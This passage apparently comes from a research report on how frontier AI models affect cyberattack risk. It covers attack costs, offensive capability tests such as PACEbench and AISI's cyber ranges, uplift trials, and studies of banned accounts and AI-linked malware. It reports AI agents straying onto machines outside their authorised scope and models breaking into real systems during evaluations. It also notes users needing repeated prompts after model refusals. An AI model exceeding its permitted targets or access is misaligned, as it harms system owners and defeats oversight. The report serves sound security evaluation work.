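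There are no confirmed deaths from either blackout in Ukraine and no widely accepted estimate of the losses. In 2015 the power came back fairly quickly because engineers could drive to the substations and work the switches by hand. A utility that depended more on automation might have taken longer. The damage would also be greater if attackers destroyed equipment that takes months to replace, which did not happen in Ukraine. Attackers have kept trying to reach such machinery, including industrial controllers in 2026.

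### Why the losses are hard to count

Even estimates of a single company's loss can differ widely. The Federal Reserve table lists Merck's cost as $670 million, but the company claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers. The lower figure covers only lost sales and expenses in 2017, while a company making a claim has reason to include everything its policy might cover. Some apparent losses are only delays. Beiersdorf told investors that €35 million of sales had moved from one quarter to the next, and many of the appointments the NHS cancelled must have taken place later.

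Early estimates are especially unreliable. Cyence and the insurance market Lloyd's of London put NotPetya's cost to the world economy at $850 million, according to ITPro's *Cyber attacks could cost the global economy £40 billion*. The eight companies in the table later reported costs that together came to more than twice that. Cyence's figure for WannaCry was probably too high, so no simple correction would fix such estimates.

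Many victims never publish their losses. Publicly traded American companies must tell investors about serious damage, but private firms and government offices do not have to. Crosignani and colleagues could therefore study only publicly traded companies.

Insurance records do not supply the missing data on what large cyberattacks cost. *Cyber Insurance* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, lists a shortage of data on past losses and a lack of common definitions among the industry's problems. It also found that insurers were excluding cyber warfare and infrastructure failures from their policies, so claims will tend to omit the largest events. Merck's insurers cited an exclusion for hostile or warlike acts when they refused to pay for losses from NotPetya. According to the New Jersey Courts summary, they lost because the exclusion required military action, and an attack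 on a civilian accounting program did not qualify.

Estimates of national totals are even less reliable. White House economists estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the United States between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. FDD's *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report*, a think tank's submission to the US Treasury, still cited this estimate ten years later. The US cyber security agency CISA reviewed published scenarios in 2020 and found estimates for a single catastrophe ranging from $2.8 billion to $1 trillion, according to the trade publication HSToday. Because the highest estimate is more than 350 times the lowest, these figures are little use for deciding how much to spend on prevention.

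### What made the attacks so costly

WannaCry and NotPetya spread so far because their victims ran the same software. Both used an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group of hackers had leaked. Microsoft had already published a fix. The NHS's technology body sent urgent alerts in March and April 2017, but it could not force trusts to act on them, and the health department had no formal way to check whether they had. Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected had unpatched or unsupported Windows computers. Most of these computers ran a version that Microsoft still supported, so installing the update would have protected them.

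NotPetya collected passwords from unpatched computers and used them to get into patched ones, so a company that had patched most of its machines could still lose them all. Crosignani and colleagues write that many firms reportedly delayed updates for fear of breaking their other software. That worry is reasonable for a factory or a hospital, and it will remain even if AI makes fixes faster to write.

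The attackers used passwords against Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare, so slow patching does not explain those attacks. They were costly because so many people depended on one company. Crosignani and colleagues found the same pattern among customers of the firms that NotPetya hit. Profits fell for customers with one to four suppliers in the relevant industry, but not for those with five or more. The journal version, *Pirates without Borders* (2023), adds that affected customers tended to drop the suppliers that had been hit for ones with better security. An individual firm can protect itself by switching suppliers, but a hospital cannot easily do so if most of the insurers it deals with use the same payment company.

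The people who released NotPetya wanted to hurt Ukraine, but it caused losses in at least 64 countries, including Russia. This matters for restrictions on AI because a user's stated target does not limit the damage from malware that spreads by itself.

These cases do not show how much AI raises the chance of another such attack. They are a few attacks that became well known because they went badly, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such attacks happen, with or without AI. The most capable part of WannaCry and NotPetya came from an intelligence agency and reached the attackers through a leak. If a model can produce a tool as good as that one, attackers no longer have to wait for a leak. Finding out whether current models can do this requires testing them.

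## Controlled tests of what the models can do

Researchers test how well a model can attack by giving it tools, a goal, and a target system they have permission to break into, then recording how far it gets. They can repeat the test with every new model, which nobody can do with a real attack. But the target they choose may be much easier or harder to break into than the networks criminals attack.

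### What the different tests measure

The simplest test is the capture-the-flag challenge, a puzzle borrowed from hacking competitions. The model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", which makes success easy to check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tracked these abilities since 2023 and has had to keep making its tests harder. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks, and no model could complete an expert-level one before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and kept from general release, succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks.

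A puzzle tests one skill at a time and always has a solution. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, added that puzzles are less complex than real networks and poorly represent defenders' monitoring. A model that solves every puzzle might still be bad at choosing a target or using one compromised machine to reach the next.

In other tests, the model is given real software with a known vulnerability and must produce a working exploit. This is close to what many criminals do, but explanations of how the exploit works have often been published, so the answer may be in the model's training data. One such benchmark, ExploitBench, consists of 20 serious flaws in past versions of the Chrome browser, according to the security company MindFort. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra exploited all of them. When OpenAI rebuilt the benchmark with flaws from the previous three months, the model scored 39%,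 according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Some of that drop may have occurred because the models remembered the older flaws from training, and some because the newer flaws are harder. Either way, the 39% figure is probably the better guide to the danger, because more machines will still lack a fix released last month than one released years ago.

Models cannot solve tests of finding zero-days from memory, because nobody has published the answers. The security testing company Irregular built one such test, FrontierCyber, and describes it in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The model gets a current, off-the-shelf system with no planted bugs and has to find a flaw and exploit it. Low scores are hard to interpret, since a model may fail because it is weak or because there was little to find. Comparing two models on the same systems avoids this problem. In Irregular's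 *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a study carried out with OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

The most demanding design is the cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attacks. The model starts with a foothold or a connection and has to take over the network, finding its own route and using what it learns on one machine to attack the next. This design is the closest to the intrusions that cost companies millions. Ranges are slow and expensive to build, so testers have only a few, and a result on one network may not hold on another.

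### Mythos Preview and zero-days

Anthropic published *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) on the day it announced the model. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, wrote in its review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), that Anthropic considered the model dangerous enough to start an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software.

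Outsiders can't easily check a company's claims about zero-days. A model can report a flaw that does not exist, so someone has to confirm each finding by hand, and the finder can't safely publish the details until the software's maker has released a fix. Until then, the public depends largely on the company's own reviewers and on the makers who receive the reports. The same limits applied to OpenAI's findings with GPT-6 Astra. MindFort writes that the model found two zero-days before its release and combined them in one attack, and that OpenAI reported both to the software's maintainers.

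AISI's own tests of Mythos Preview provide some independent support for Anthropic's claims. AISI found that the model could discover and exploit vulnerabilities on its own when it was directed to attack and given network access. AISI said these tasks would take human professionals days.

According to Epoch AI, sceptics have pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks. This weakens the claim that Mythos Preview was unique, but not the claim that it was dangerous, because a second model with the same abilities makes them more widespread. Withholding one model also achieves less if another developer offers its equal.

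### PACEbench in February 2026

At the beginning of 2026 the models on the market were much better at single exploits than at whole attacks. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, measured the difference with PACEbench, a set of 32 simulated targets. The team, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gave each model five tries at every target and counted one success as a pass. They combined the results into a score between 0 and 1:

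score = 0.2A + 0.3B + 0.3C + 0.2D

Each letter stands for a model's average result on one group of targets. The table gives the two models that did best.

| Group | Targets | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one machine with one known vulnerability | 17 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| B: several machines, usually with sound ones among them | 7 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| C: machines the model can reach only through others | 5 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
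| D: a vulnerable website behind a firewall | 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Overall score | 32 | 0.335 | 0.280 |

Sonnet 4.5 broke into 10 of the 17 single machines. Both models did worse when there were several machines, and Liu and colleagues attribute much of this to agents getting stuck looking for flaws in machines that had none. Someone who aims a model at arbitrary targets on the internet would have the same problem, since many of those machines will have no flaw that the model can use.

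The hardest chained target required exploiting three flaws across two connected networks, and no model finished it. Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got into the first machine but stalled when they had to use it to reach the next one.

Liu and colleagues report inconsistent results for group D. They write that no model got past any of the three firewalls, but their score table lists one success each for three models. If the text is right, Sonnet 4.5's overall score should be about 0.27 and GPT-5.2's about 0.21. The same model would still come first, but the inconsistency leaves it unclear whether any of the models could get past an up-to-date defence.

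Liu and colleagues also stopped each attempt after 80 steps for single machines and 150 for everything else. Some models might have got further with more steps. The limit matters most for the chained targets, which take the longest, so it may partly explain the low scores in group C.

### The UK institute's ranges

Within two months of the PACEbench report, a model had completed a longer attack chain than the one that every model in that report failed to complete. AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to carry it out. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus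 4.6.

GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the range, in an evaluation covered by Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. This version also completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to an AISI announcement quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

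| Range | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, May version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models of similar ability. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would beat the older by three or more successes about one time in eight by chance. More importantly, models from two companies could do something in May that none had done in March.

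AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access to them. Because The Last Ones had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms, AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

AISI built the Zero Energy test range over five months with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for corporate work, management and research. The network follows many recommended practices, such as a dedicated workstation for administrators and attack-detection software on each machine. Unlike in earlier ranges, the testers did not build in a weak path for the model to find, and they did not know of one.

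AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports a test in which models had to gain administrator control of the research section, starting with a connection to the network but no password for it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and a fault unrelated to the model stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

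*AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the most detail on how the models worked. Without being told how to proceed, they formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

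The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model use with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

These prices are low enough to matter for Herley's break-even rule. If the model succeeded in only one of 20 tries (an invented rate) against a real, defended company, each success would cost $3,360, far less than the $165,000 average ransom that Murray and colleagues assumed for small firms. Turning access into money would cost extra.

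Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not describe what an ordinary customer could do.
- Defensive software ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to its alerts.
- One Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
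- The network was small and ran entirely on its own machines, while most organisations rely on cloud services.

AISI had also misconfigured a router. It had intended the models to break into the company's outward-facing servers first, but they could instead pose as machines inside the network and reach protected systems directly. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the models could get in from the internet, but it is still good evidence of what they can do once inside, which is the stage where PACEbench's models got stuck. Real attackers also often bypass the outer defences, using a stolen password or a phishing email. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably faced the same set-up, and if so, the mistake alone did not make the range easy.

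The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, but expects to test other companies' models.

### Trials with people

A range test shows what a model can do by itself. The labour argument is also about uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. Researchers can measure uplift directly by giving a model to some people and not to others, but few have done this for attacks. AISI did not measure uplift in the Zero Energy tests.

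The research organisation RAND was commissioned to run the main trial, which took place between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 157 people, ranging from novices to people with technical skills, were divided at random into two roughly equal groups. One group could use leading chatbots of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other had no AI. Participants worked through three chains of tasks involving moving through networks, exploiting operating systems, and finding and using vulnerabilities.

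The effect of AI access was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Hardly anyone finished the two harder chains, with or without AI. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not statistically significant either.

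The trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, and fewer still at each skill level, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect and does not show that the chatbots were useless. The chatbots helped novices mainly at the start of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, rather than making them better at every step. If so, AI may do more to increase the number of people who attempt an attack than to improve the attacks.

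The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the uplift from restricted models, and people with unrestricted versions might have done better.

The results of the RAND trial, published in May 2026, were soon out of date. In June, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported a test of the same challenges on Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming agents, with Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given up to eight hours. The researchers gave the agents instructions that contained no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a program hung.

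Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do what almost nobody in the trial could. This seems likely, but they did not test it on novices, who might give worse instructions or give up when something goes wrong. In at least one run, the model also had an unfair advantage because it used progress that a different model had already made on the same target. The comparison does show how much the harness matters. A chatbot's user has to run each command and work out why it failed, which is probably what the novices could not do.

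*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a trial from China, tested agents with people in control of them. The researchers matched 40 people in 20 pairs by their experience of penetration testing, which means authorised break-ins that companies pay for. One member of each pair could use Claude Code with a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the other had no AI. Everyone had eight hours to find and demonstrate weaknesses in identical copies of a network. The researchers chose the DeepSeek model partly because it rarely interrupted such work on safety grounds.

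Participants with AI produced more valid findings than those without it and covered more of the network, and more of them demonstrated weaknesses on its internal machines. But the highest individual score went to someone working without AI. Yu and colleagues also ran the agent alone for the same length of time, and it did not gain a foothold on any internal machine. Testing only the agent would therefore have missed that people working with it got further than it did alone.

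The participants with AI also strayed much more often onto machines they did not have permission to test. Yu and colleagues found that which targets the agent treated as allowed could change during the work, sometimes because of what the human told it. These testers were trying to stay within the rules, which supports the worry that an agent may exceed the limits of an authorised test even when its user means to respect them.

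The largest comparison is much weaker evidence because teams were not randomly assigned to use AI. The training company Hack The Box held a three-day contest with 36 challenges, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, against 46% of the others, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. The teams that used agents may have been more motivated or more skilled to begin with.

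Accounts of the contest also differ on who gained most. Help Net Security reports that the advantage in solving challenges was largest among lower-ranked teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. Both could be true, since low-ranked teams may still be experienced, but the contest cannot establish whether AI mainly helps beginners.

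The remaining studies are smaller or concern other tasks. Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed one student with no hacking experience who used an AI agent to attempt competition puzzles. Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, tested 58 people on defensive work and found that a model helped them recognise phishing emails and intrusions. Neither provides much evidence of how many more attacks a criminal could carry out.

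No published trial in this group gave novices an unrestricted frontier model of late 2026 and measured what they could break into. The Zero Energy results make such a trial less informative than it would have been a year ago, at least about the technical part of an attack, because the user's skill matters much less if the model can complete that part alone. The trial could still measure whether an untrained person can choose a worthwhile victim, stay hidden and get paid.

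### How far the results carry over to real attacks

The lack of defenders is probably the main reason these tests overstate how well an attacker would do in reality. In a test range where nobody responds to alarms, a model can keep trying until something works, whereas a company's security team, if it is good, might throw the attacker out after the first failed attempt. Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol was weak at operational security, which includes staying hidden, and at making decisions under time pressure. Zero Energy did not test whether Sol's successors have overcome these weaknesses. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need people who try to detect and stop the model, although such tests cost more and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

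Many real companies, however, are not much better at noticing an intruder. The US agency CISA had its own specialists attack two critical infrastructure organisations with permission. They gained control of central systems at both, and only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Two organisations are too few to generalise from, but they show that a range without active defenders can closely resemble a real network.

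Small budgets and weak harnesses can make tests understate what a model can do. In the April tests, AISI allowed each attempt 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, and AISI expected it to get further with more tokens. AISI also said that a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the Zero Energy results. A failed test therefore shows only that the model failed with those tools and that budget, and an attacker who can afford a hundred attempts may need only one to succeed.

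Tests on real systems can fill some of the gaps, such as the lack of cloud services in Zero Energy. In a separate exercise, AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for errors in a test copy of its own cloud platform. It found several, including a previously unnoticed one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The models worked with the platform's own engineers, so the exercise is stronger evidence that models can find flaws than that they can break in from outside.

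During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also accidentally got into real systems outside the test (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In most cases they used basic methods, such as exposed passwords. Real networks can evidently be easier to enter than a test range that experts spent months securing.

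None of these tests measures how often people will use a model to attack. Martin wrote in September that software makers had been releasing fixes at record rates since the Five Eyes warning in June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. That comparison does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra, the most capable model AISI has tested, which came out later. Even for earlier models, the tests cannot explain the gap between fixes and observed attacks, because they start with attackers who already have a target and a model that carries out their requests. Finding out whether many such attackers exist requires records of actual misuse.

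## Banned accounts and captured malware

Records of real misuse come mostly from AI developers, who can see what their users ask for, and security companies, which can see the malicious files that turn up on their customers' computers. Two studies from 2026, one based on each kind of record, seem to disagree. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, and concluded that attackers who use AI were becoming more numerous and more dangerous. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers 405 malware samples with some link to AI. Unit 42 found only 12 of them on computers in use, and concluded that most AI malware was experimental.

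### Anthropic's banned accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through automated checks and its own investigators, and banned them between March 2025 and March 2026. Of the accounts banned that year, Guru and colleagues studied only those with enough detail on record to classify the user's methods, so the sample is not random. It probably favours people who worked with Claude for some time, because an account closed after one suspicious request would leave little to classify.

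They summarised each account's activity and matched each method in the summary to an entry in the ATT&CK database. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 methods, with a median of 16 methods per account. A match shows that the user sought the model's help with a method, but not that the code worked or that anyone ran it against a victim. Anthropic also supplied 11 months of this data for Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, so the figures in that report are not independent confirmation.

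Developing malware was the most common use, with 560 accounts (67%). Users of 65% of the accounts had Claude help disguise files or code, and users of 55% had it help weaken a system's defences. They used it much less once they were inside a network. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement to other machines. Lateral movement, privilege escalation, copying data out and doing final damage together made up 8.7% of all observations.

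The later stages may be so rare because many users never got into a network. Those who did may have preferred to do the delicate work themselves, and Claude may also have refused to help. If refusals were the main reason, people would use an unrestricted model more at these stages, but the study cannot separate the three explanations.

Guru and colleagues then gave each account a score from 0 to 100, which they call the AI Risk Enablement Score. It has three parts: how threatening the user appears, how much the model contributed to the harm the user wanted, and how much damage followed or could have followed. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors:

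risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

If any factor is zero, the result is zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack that lacks a necessary ingredient fails. Anthropic wanted to know which users most deserved its attention, so it added the parts instead:

score = threat profile + model's contribution + impact

Suppose an inexperienced user who means no harm experiments with a programming agent and ends up with an exploit that can spread by itself. Multiplying the parts of the score would give zero because there was no malicious intent, even though the user now has dangerous code. Multiplying would also give zero if a criminal had built working malware with Claude but investigators knew of no victim, which is when stopping the criminal would do the most good. Adding the parts gives both cases a score that reflects whichever parts are present.

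Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not estimate the chance of a successful attack. An account that scores 60 is not twice as dangerous as one that scores 30. The account of a known criminal who got a little help can also have the same total score as that of a beginner who got a lot.

The average score was 46.8, and the 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4. Part of that difference may come from the scoring itself, because lateral movement is among the activities Anthropic weights most heavily. Guru and colleagues took technical skill out of the score and found that it correlated only weakly with the rest (0.28, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The number of methods a user tried was an equally poor guide to risk. The espionage campaign GTG-1002 scored the full 100 with 30 methods, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each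 used.

This gives some support to the argument that a model can substitute for skill, since unskilled users were nearly as likely as skilled ones to do things that worried Anthropic. The support is limited because doing something that worries Anthropic is easier than robbing a company. Four-fifths of the banned accounts had used the Claude Code agent, whereas hardly anyone discussed agents on the underground forums that Hughes and colleagues searched. Claude Code users were no riskier on average than users of the ordinary chat window, perhaps because an agent had become the normal way to get code written.

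### The rise in riskier accounts

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a shift from preparing attacks to carrying them out, and say that users with little or moderate skill were part of that shift.

They also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught, so the riskier share can rise without any change in behaviour if the company gets better at catching riskier accounts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 low-risk and 400 riskier accounts misused Claude in each half-year, and that Anthropic caught half of the low-risk ones both times. If it caught a quarter of the riskier accounts in the first half-year and five-eighths in the second, the sample would go from 200 low-risk and 100 riskier accounts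 to 200 and 250, and the riskier share would rise from 33% to 56%.

Better detection could explain the whole rise only if Anthropic had become two and a half times as good at catching riskier users within about six months, while getting no better at catching the rest. That seems like a large improvement for such a short time, so detection probably accounts for only part of the rise. Outsiders can't tell how large that part is.

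Detection could also have raised the scores if investigators recorded more about each user in the second half, since this would have given them more grounds for a high score. The median number of methods per account stayed at 16, which is some evidence against this, but one well-documented data theft can raise a score without adding many methods to the list. If many accounts were just below the cut-off for medium risk, a small general increase in scores would also have moved many of them above it.

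The mix of methods changed in the direction that Guru and colleagues describe. Looking up the accounts on a system, which usually means the user is already inside it, rose by 8.9%, and automated copying of data out of a network rose by 6.2%. Building attack tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. The changes are modest, and better detection of live intrusions would produce the same pattern.

Claude also improved during the year. Part of the score measures the model's contribution, so the same request could have scored higher in February 2026 than in April 2025 because Claude gave a better answer. That would be a real increase in uplift even if users had become no more ambitious.

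The claim that the number of such attackers is growing is less well supported. The number of banned accounts depends on how many people misuse a model, how hard the company looks for them and how many accounts each person opens. The study also doesn't cover people who used other models.

### Unit 42's malware samples

Unit 42 took its 405 samples from Palo Alto's malware analysis service, from VirusTotal (a site where people upload suspicious files for checking) and from published research. The team counted a file as AI-linked if AI was part of how the malware worked, how it reached people or how it was branded. Under this broad rule, the samples included both ransomware that relied on a language model and programs that secretly mined cryptocurrency and had "ChatGPT" in their filenames.

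The team then searched the records of Palo Alto's security software for these files. Twelve of them, or 3%, had turned up on customers' computers between December 2024 and June 2025. Network records, which went back to June 2024, contained 15 to 20 of the files. Unit 42, which has a commercial interest in the claim, says Palo Alto's products blocked every sample that customers encountered.

Most of the other samples were demonstrations that researchers had written. Some demanded ransom payments to an address from which nobody can collect money, and many could attack only the author's own machine or a private network. Other samples were copies that companies had submitted to test their own defences. A third group was ordinary malware with an AI product's name on it.

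The success rate of criminals who use AI must be higher than 3%, because the total includes files that researchers and testers never meant to reach a victim. Without those files, the same 12 would make up a larger share. The criminals' rate could still be low, but it can't be calculated from the study.

The 12 samples are also a mixed group. The text describes seven versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers think its makers wrote partly with AI, but the list of files at the end contains eight, the number needed to reach 12. Unit 42 sees the speed of the work, seven versions in six days in January 2025, as a sign of AI assistance. This is weak evidence, since a programmer can change a few settings and produce a new version in minutes.

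The most widespread sample was a fake recipe-finding app, which was found at more than 50 organisations and triggered over 9,600 alerts. Unit 42 treats it as a case of criminals exploiting the appeal of AI products. The remaining three were a fake Dropbox installer, a program that steals information, and a file posing as part of an antivirus product. The team included the last because it arrived alongside AI-branded lures. AI had therefore helped write some of the 12 samples, while others only used its appeal to attract victims.

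### What a search for files misses

Unit 42 searched for exact copies of known files, so it would have missed any copy that an attacker had altered with a model. The search also covered only computers with Palo Alto's software, which leaves out other security companies' customers and the many small firms with no comparable protection. A sample entered the collection only if somebody had noticed a connection with AI, so malware whose author had removed every trace of the model would count as ordinary malware or not appear at all.

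The security company Huntress found that on 3 June 2026 an attacker logged in to a network with stolen credentials and ran a script that listed its users and computers (SC Media, *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion*, 2026). The script had several signs of being written by an AI model, including a placeholder where the victim's server name should have been and a title that ended "FULLY FIXED". The attacker probably had it made for that one job, so nobody could have found it by searching for a known file. Huntress could study the script only because its staff recovered and rebuilt it.

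Some attackers need no new malware. In their November article *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026), also of Unit 42, tracked campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to automate intrusions with standard tools. The team had already changed its emphasis in August, the same month as the malware study. According to Kapko (2026), in *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, it warned then that the first attacks by AI agents had begun and that organisations were unprepared for what would follow. The warning is compatible with the study, because the study's records from customers' computers stop in June 2025 and the warning was about 2026.

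The security company Arctic Wolf collected far more material by searching several malware collections for files with traces of a language model. It found 22,331 such files between February 2025 and February 2026, almost exactly the period of Anthropic's study. The traces included tutorial-style comments, emoji, and citation marks that a chatbot had left in the code. Many of the files appeared to come from the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025. Researchers examined a subset by hand, and more than half of those files had names beginning with "deepseek".

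Arctic Wolf linked only 1.4% of the files to known groups or targeted attacks and attributed most of the rest to unknown or less skilled authors. The second claim is doubtful because skilled authors are more likely to delete the emoji and are harder to identify, so the method finds the careless ones. Some authors were plainly beginners, since their programs tried to load components that do not exist and failed before doing any harm.

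At the time of collection, antivirus programs that look for known malware did not flag 39% of the files. Arctic Wolf takes this as a sign that much of the code was new, though some files may also have gone unflagged because they were broken or harmless. When the company tested a selection in its laboratory, its own product stopped most of them before they could start. Unit 42 likewise reports that none of its samples needed a new detection method, because AI changed how people wrote the malware but not what it did.

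Malware that queries a model while running is a narrower category. *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* (Geller, 2025) reports that Google had found at least five families by November 2025. About 8% of the files in Arctic Wolf's collection, or some 1,800, contained code for contacting a model. The two counts can both be correct because one family may include hundreds of slightly different files, and Google may have left out crude experiments. Most of the uses Arctic Wolf observed were primitive, such as having the model invent a name or write a message.

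### Why both samples can be right

An attack that starts with a request to a model hurts someone only if the model gives a useful answer, the code works, someone sends it to a victim, and it gets past the victim's defences. Anthropic sees the request and the answer but rarely learns how the attack ended. A security company sees the attack when it reaches the victim, and usually can't tell what the attacker asked a model several weeks earlier.

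| | Guru and colleagues | Unit 42 | Arctic Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they counted | 832 accounts | 405 files | 22,331 files |
| Period | March 2025 to March 2026 | Customers' computers, December 2024 to June 2025 | February 2025 to February 2026 |
| Basis for inclusion | Anthropic banned the account and had enough detail | Any link to AI, even a name | Traces of a model in the file |
| Stage they could see | Requests and preparation | Arrival at a customer's computer | Upload to a malware collection |
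| Main gap | Users of other models; whether an attack followed | Attacks without a known file; other companies' customers | Authors who removed the traces; whether an attack followed |

Anthropic found 560 accounts that developed malware, while Palo Alto found 12 files. We would expect counts like these if most people who ask a model for malware never manage to use it against anyone. Some are only curious, others give up, and many probably write something that any decent security program will stop. Dividing the 12 files by the 560 accounts doesn't give a 2% success rate, because one account can produce many files, the people behind the 12 files may never have used Claude, and the two studies' periods overlap by only about four months.

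That short overlap also means Unit 42's result is not evidence against Anthropic's finding of a rise, because the riskier accounts became the majority after the records from customers' computers ended.

The two studies also differ in how well they cover the most dangerous users. Anthropic scored the 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement as the most worrying group. An agent that moves through a network with stolen passwords and standard administrative tools may leave no malware behind, so a collection of malicious files would contain little from these users, however many there were. A low count of AI malware is therefore reassuring about amateurs who write ransomware but has almost no bearing on agents that carry out intrusions.

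When a model refuses to write malware, most of the time it probably prevents something that would have come to nothing or that ordinary security software would have caught. A refusal is likely to prevent more harm when an agent is already working inside a network, because there are fewer later chances to stop it. Providers would still want to stop malware earlier if they knew which requests would lead to an attack, but they can't tell this from the samples.

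### Vulnerabilities recorded and exploited in 2026

Public records of software vulnerabilities show a similar gap between how many are found and how many are used in attacks. Researchers and companies register newly found flaws in an international catalogue called CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the tracking company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November, while another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 48,150 for all of 2025. It adds that about 1.4% of the 2026 vulnerabilities had been used in attacks, a share that VulnCheck describes as stable.

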